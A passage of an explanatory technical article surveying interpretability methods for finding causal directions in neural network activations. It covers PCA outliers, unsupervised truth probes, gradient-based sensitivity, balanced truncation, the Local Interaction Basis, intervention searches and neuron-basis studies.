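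The experiment doesn't refute the claim that every causal direction is an outlier. In a layer with hundreds of units, a direction with 5% of the variance would have well over an even share and would probably pass the noise edge. But when Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature moved to lower and lower components. In a model that computes thousands of features, the same process could push some features into the bulk.

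Part of the difference comes from the order of learning. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can check whether exactly one of two inputs is on by testing for "either but not both", or by testing for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate values, so the variance spreads over several directions. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of that feature's inputs, the gap disappeared.

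How common a feature is also affects its variance. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. This is partly because a feature's variance includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is how often the feature occurs. That factor is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one, even if the network treats them identically.

Networks don't always favor easy features. When networks were trained to classify an object's color, texture and shape, a standard convolutional network devoted most variance to color, the easiest feature. ResNets, which add each block's input to its output, favored shape, even though they also learned color first. In the small networks, training with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units, eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. Transformers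 trained to report several features in sequence devoted more variance to the ones they reported earlier. A feature's variance therefore depends on many details of training as well as on the feature's role.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the strongest signals because they are the easiest to find. Interventions don't remove this bias, because researchers usually use methods that favor high variance to choose which directions to test. Even if tests confirm that every chosen direction is causal, the network may also use directions that no one tested.

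### Choosing inputs can create an outlier

Variance also depends on the inputs. Suppose a fraction p of the inputs has some property, and having it moves the activation by a distance D along a direction u. If everything else is noise with variance σ² in every direction, u is a spike of strength

θ = p(1 − p)D²/σ²

With 7,680 samples in 768 dimensions, the detection threshold for θ is 0.32. If D = 2σ and half of the inputs have the property, θ is 1, well above the threshold, and PC1 will point close to u. If only one input in a thousand has it, θ is 0.004, and an outlier would appear only with about 48 million samples. The network responds to u in the same way in both cases. A direction below the threshold can therefore control behavior, and an audit that examines only outliers could miss it.

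Researchers have used this effect to find directions for truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes a method that runs the model on each question twice, once with each of two opposite answers. It normalizes the two sets of activations separately and subtracts one from the other. The first answer is true for some questions and false for others, so the difference along a truth direction changes sign between questions. PC1 of these differences often separated true answers from false ones without labels.

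The top components can easily reflect another contrast in the inputs instead. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) added either "banana" or "shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. The language model, Chinchilla, was unchanged, but the top three components then grouped the prompts mainly by the added word and less prominently by whether the review was positive.

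How researchers normalize a set of activations can change what PC1 represents. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats the experiment with random words. PC1 of the differences separated the two added words when the researchers normalized the activations over the whole dataset, but it separated true answers from false ones when they normalized each cluster of similar activations separately.

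A contrast can also be so consistent that PCA misses it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers pairs of activations that all differ by the same vector, which is the ideal steering direction. Averaging the differences recovers this vector, but PCA on the differences doesn't, because they don't vary and so have no first principal component.

The concept a direction encodes can also change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on activations from Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model in a prompt that it was "opposite day" and included two examples of reversed answers. After this prompt, the classifier scored the false answers to new science questions as more factual than the true ones.

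To correct for this, they trained a new classifier on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. It still failed when they replayed a conversation about the model's consciousness. Scores stayed roughly the same for general questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. Steering along the same direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation. An outlier that encodes one thing at the start of a conversation may therefore encode something else by the end.

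## Which methods find causal directions better than variance does?

The effect of removing a direction depends on its variance and on the network's sensitivity to it, but principal component analysis measures only the variance. Other methods also use the network's output. Some compute gradients, while others remove directions or swap values between inputs and measure how the output changes.

### Ranking directions by sensitivity

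*Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) presents a way to find the combinations of inputs that most affect a function f. It multiplies the gradient by its own transpose and averages over the data:

G = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

This matrix is the gradient covariance, computed without subtracting the mean. For a unit vector v, vᵀGv is the mean squared slope of f along v. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the active subspace. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) notes that f is constant along any eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero.

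A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, so G becomes the average of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian. Computing every row of J would be slow. *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (2022) avoids a similar problem by taking the gradient of a randomly weighted sum of the outputs. If the weights are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average over many draws gives the same G.

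*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses a modified Jacobian that reproduces a model's output almost exactly for a single input. Many of the Jacobian's singular vectors with the largest singular values correspond to concepts related to the most likely next token.

G doesn't account for how far activations move, so a direction along which they never vary can rank first, although removing it would change nothing. Some functions also have no active subspace. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) gives the example of the squared length of x, which depends equally on every direction.

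The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages J instead of JᵀJ across a thousand prompts, including the effects on all later tokens. Effects that change sign between contexts therefore cancel, whereas they would add up in JᵀJ. Multiplying the averaged J by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later.

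Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these directions account for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. When researchers removed the most active ones at every token, performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, but the model still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions produce gradients noisy enough to corrupt the original lens's average. Their successor method groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly amounts to discarding the bad groups.

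### Combining variance with sensitivity

Balanced truncation is a method from control theory for simplifying a model of a system. It keeps the directions that inputs easily excite and that strongly affect the outputs. The 2022 paper on nonlinear systems extends the method using the covariance of the system's states, C, and the covariance of the gradients, G. For a network, C is the activation covariance. The paper ranks directions by the eigenvalues of CG.

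Unlike variance, these eigenvalues do not change when an edit multiplies everything written along a direction by ten and makes everything that reads from it ten times less sensitive.

In a small example, an activation has two uncorrelated coordinates, x₁ with variance 4 and x₂ with variance 1. The network computes two outputs, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₂, whose variances sum to 6. The rows of C are (4, 0) and (0, 1), those of G are (1, 1) and (1, 2), and those of CG are (4, 4) and (1, 2).

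The leading eigenvectors of C, CG and G point 0, 17 and 58 degrees away from the x₁ axis:

| Direction | Variance | Squared sensitivity | Effect of removing it | Output variance lost if the method keeps only one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, first by variance | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 17°, first by balanced truncation | 3.74 | 1.65 | 6.17 | 0.76 |
| 58°, first by sensitivity | 1.83 | 2.62 | 4.79 | 1.21 |

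The directions rank 0°, 17°, 58° by variance and 58°, 17°, 0° by sensitivity. The product of variance and sensitivity, which gives the effect of removing a direction, ranks them 17°, 58°, 0°. If we can keep only one number from each activation, balanced truncation loses the least output variance. No other linear method can do better when the outputs are linear.

Balanced truncation loses only 0.76 because it reads and writes along different directions. It measures x₁ + 1.24x₂, then writes the result back along the 17° direction. An ordinary projection would both read and write along the 17° direction and lose 1.70, so the method depends on the reading direction as well as the writing direction.

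*Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026) describes the nonlinear version as a natural tool for chaotic systems with rare extreme events. Instabilities push these systems away from their usual states, so a direction with little variance can matter a lot.

The method averages variance and sensitivity separately, so it can overrate a direction if the output is sensitive to it only when the activation is close to its average. Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes, so both methods can miss a direction that changes the output only when the activation crosses a threshold.

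### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, applied a similar combination to neural networks. Their method, LIB, works backwards from the last layer:

1. Compute the principal components of a layer's activations and drop those with almost no variance.
2. Rescale the remaining components so that each has variance 1.
3. Compute the Jacobian from these coordinates to the next layer's LIB directions, over the whole dataset.
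4. Use its right singular vectors as the new directions, drop those with almost no effect, and scale the rest by their singular values.

Because step 2 builds the variance into the coordinates, the singular values in step 4 reflect both variance and sensitivity.

LIB worked well on small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In the middle layer, about 14 principal components across the five networks seemed irrelevant to the output, compared with 3 LIB directions. In the final layer, many principal components were irrelevant, but no LIB directions were. However, LIB directions were not clearly better at separating the frequencies the networks use to add.

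In small image classifiers with ten categories, six of animals and four of vehicles, LIB found a single direction in each layer that was almost solely responsible for telling animals from vehicles. Principal component analysis spread the distinction over several directions. Setting the value along the LIB direction to the average for the image's true group raised accuracy on the ten categories from 47.6% to 54.6%, which shows that the network uses this direction to tell the two groups apart, as expected.

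The method did not carry over to language models. In GPT-2, LIB directions were no easier to interpret than principal components. With either set, the researchers could remove 80–95% of the connections between directions in adjacent layers before the loss rose by 0.1. LIB's advantage on this test was small and noisy.

The top LIB direction in GPT-2 marked the first token, and the next three also tracked position. A method that includes sensitivity still ranks this kind of outlier highly because the model depends on it. Removing PC1 beforehand, as Delisle and Tan did for sparse autoencoders, might reveal more directions that represent content.

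Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed because it cannot find more directions than a layer has dimensions, while language models may store more features than that in superposition. They conclude that LIB in its current form does not suit large language models, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

### Searching by intervention

Causal basis extraction, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for the direction whose removal changes a model's predictions most. It removes a direction by mean ablation and measures the KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new predictions. After finding the direction with the largest average divergence, it repeats the search among directions at right angles to those it has already found.

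Belrose and colleagues searched for causal directions using the tuned lens, a learned linear map that predicts the model's final output from a middle layer. They then removed the same directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small effect on the model. This shows that the lens is a good stand-in for the later layers, but it doesn't measure how much better the directions are than principal components.

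The search takes a lot of compute because it optimizes one direction at a time, until it has as many directions as the layer has dimensions. It can also favor directions whose removal causes new disturbances. In the two-coordinate example, removing the direction at about 31 degrees has the largest mean squared effect, 6.9, which is more than the outputs' total variance of 6. The removal transfers some of x₁'s variation to x₂, where it disturbs both outputs. Keeping only that direction would lose 1.52, twice as much as balanced truncation loses.

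One advantage of the Jacobian lens over this approach is that it finds directions that affect a language model's output without searching for each one separately. It uses the model's own gradients instead of a trained substitute.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is more specific. The researcher first names a variable, such as which of two people a sentence mentions first, and predicts how the output should change if that variable changes. DAS then learns a subspace for which this intervention produces the predicted outputs:

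x + VVᵀ(x′ − x)

As before, x′ is the activation from an input with a different value of the variable, and the columns of V span the subspace. Gradient descent adjusts V to make the outputs match the predictions as closely as possible. With this method, Makelov and colleagues found the direction in GPT-2's residual stream that they used to make the model prefer the wrong name.

DAS can't discover a variable that nobody has thought of. Because it optimizes directly for a successful patch, it may also find a patch that works through a normally inactive pathway. Researchers still use DAS, and Liu and Chen's 2026 study added checks for such pathways.

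### Can activations alone reveal the computation?

A 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argues that studying activations one layer at a time is likely to reveal patterns that describe the activations well ("features of the activations") instead of the variables that the network's computations use ("features of the model").

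Some of these patterns come from the data. If a network receives two inputs that always lie on a complicated curve, its activations will trace out some version of that curve even if it processes the inputs as if they were unrelated. Simple correlation has the same effect. If two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their principal components have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, even if the network doesn't use the correlation.

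Other patterns are by-products of the computation. The essay's example is a network that uses ten neurons to approximate x². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron values affects the output, and nothing in the activations distinguishes it from the other directions.

A network with two neurons shows that the direction with the most variance can have no effect on the output. The neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output is their sum, |x|. If x follows a standard normal distribution, PC1 is (1, −1)/√2 and the value along it is x/√2. PC1 holds 73% of the variance, but removing it doesn't change the output, because its gain is zero. PC2, which is (1, 1)/√2, holds the other 27% and completely determines the output.

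One commenter on the essay proposed analyzing gradients. In the two-neuron network, the gradient of the output is always (1, 1), so the gradient covariance identifies PC2 immediately. The essay's reply agreed that gradients contain information that activations lack and cited earlier work combining the two, but expressed doubt that any public method could handle all of the essay's examples. Using gradients offers a remedy but also supports the essay's main argument, since a gradient depends on the later layers.

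Another commenter replied that researchers can check whether a feature is causal by changing it and observing the output. The authors responded that this gives only some evidence, and that it is hard to know how the model should behave after the change. For spectral outliers, this method can test each outlier, but it can't reveal causal directions that aren't outliers.

A third dispute concerns how finely to divide concepts. Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read color and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn four features, one for each combination, such as "red square", because then only one needs to be active at a time. A critic argued that knowing the model represents red squares would still be valuable, even if it treats color and shape as separate variables. The reply was that the same defense would justify studying raw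 neurons, since every feature is some combination of them.

### Are single neurons a better basis?

In 2026, several researchers argued for studying neurons, the hidden units of an MLP, directly. The architecture gives no coordinate of the residual stream a special role, but an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the hidden activations would change what the network computes. Principal component analysis doesn't account for this, because rotating the activations only rotates the eigenvectors with them.

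*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern models are understandable. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one considers.

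*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel, which seem unrelated, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

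Neurons can also be useful for intervention. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered models about as well as trained methods do, using the vectors that neurons write to the residual stream.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how many neurons a model needs for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B increased the loss by only 2.9%. Unlike a fixed set of principal components, the neurons kept change from token to token, so the model may need far more than 7.8% of its neurons over a whole text.

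The result also varies between models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore use a smaller share of its neurons and still have more of them to explain for each token.

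If these findings hold up, they are a reason to doubt that individual eigenvectors are meaningful units. Let neuron i write its activation aᵢ along a fixed vector dᵢ in the residual stream. If the neurons' activations are uncorrelated, together they contribute this to the covariance:

Σ variance(aᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

This has the same form as the covariance of features in superposition. In GPT-2, each layer has 3,072 MLP neurons but only 768 residual-stream dimensions, so the eigenvectors can't match every neuron's vector. Most components will mix the outputs of many neurons, even if each neuron has only one function.

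Single neurons are not the right unit for every question. Shone and Dunlap found that corrupting a model's answer about a fact typically requires editing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is readable but spread across them. A direction that combines these neurons could describe how the model uses the fact better than any one of them.

### How many directions can the data resolve?

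Gradient methods still need a spectral baseline, because they also estimate a matrix from a finite sample. Suppose a network is equally sensitive to all 768 directions, and its gradients behave like independent noise. The largest eigenvalue of the estimated G would be about 3.5 times the average with 1,000 gradient samples, and 1.18 times the average with 100,000. Without a baseline, a researcher could mistake this sampling error for a small set of especially important directions.

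Correlation between tokens in the same sequence, which inflates activation spectra, can also affect gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues computed GPT-2's Jacobians on 512,000 tokens from 500 sequences. With one gradient per token, the noise edge would be about 1.08 times the average eigenvalue if the tokens were all independent, but about 5 times the average if each sequence counted as only one independent sample.

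Balanced truncation combines the errors of two estimates. Let γ_C and γ_G be the aspect ratios for the activation and gradient samples. If both sets of samples are independent noise with variance 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of CG average 1, with a variance of about γ_C + γ_G. Collecting millions of activations therefore doesn't help much if there are only a few thousand gradients.

*Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* recommends choosing the number of directions by the largest gap between successive eigenvalues of G. A large gap means that random sampling can estimate the subspace on one side of it accurately.

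Real gradients may be too uneven for the Marchenko-Pastur edge to be reliable, given the noisy positions that Ayonrinde and Lindsey found. A more robust check is to run the whole method on two separate sets of documents and compare the resulting subspaces. If the top five directions span nearly the same subspace both times but the top six do not, the data can resolve five directions. More gradients might resolve the sixth, which could still have a large effect on the output.
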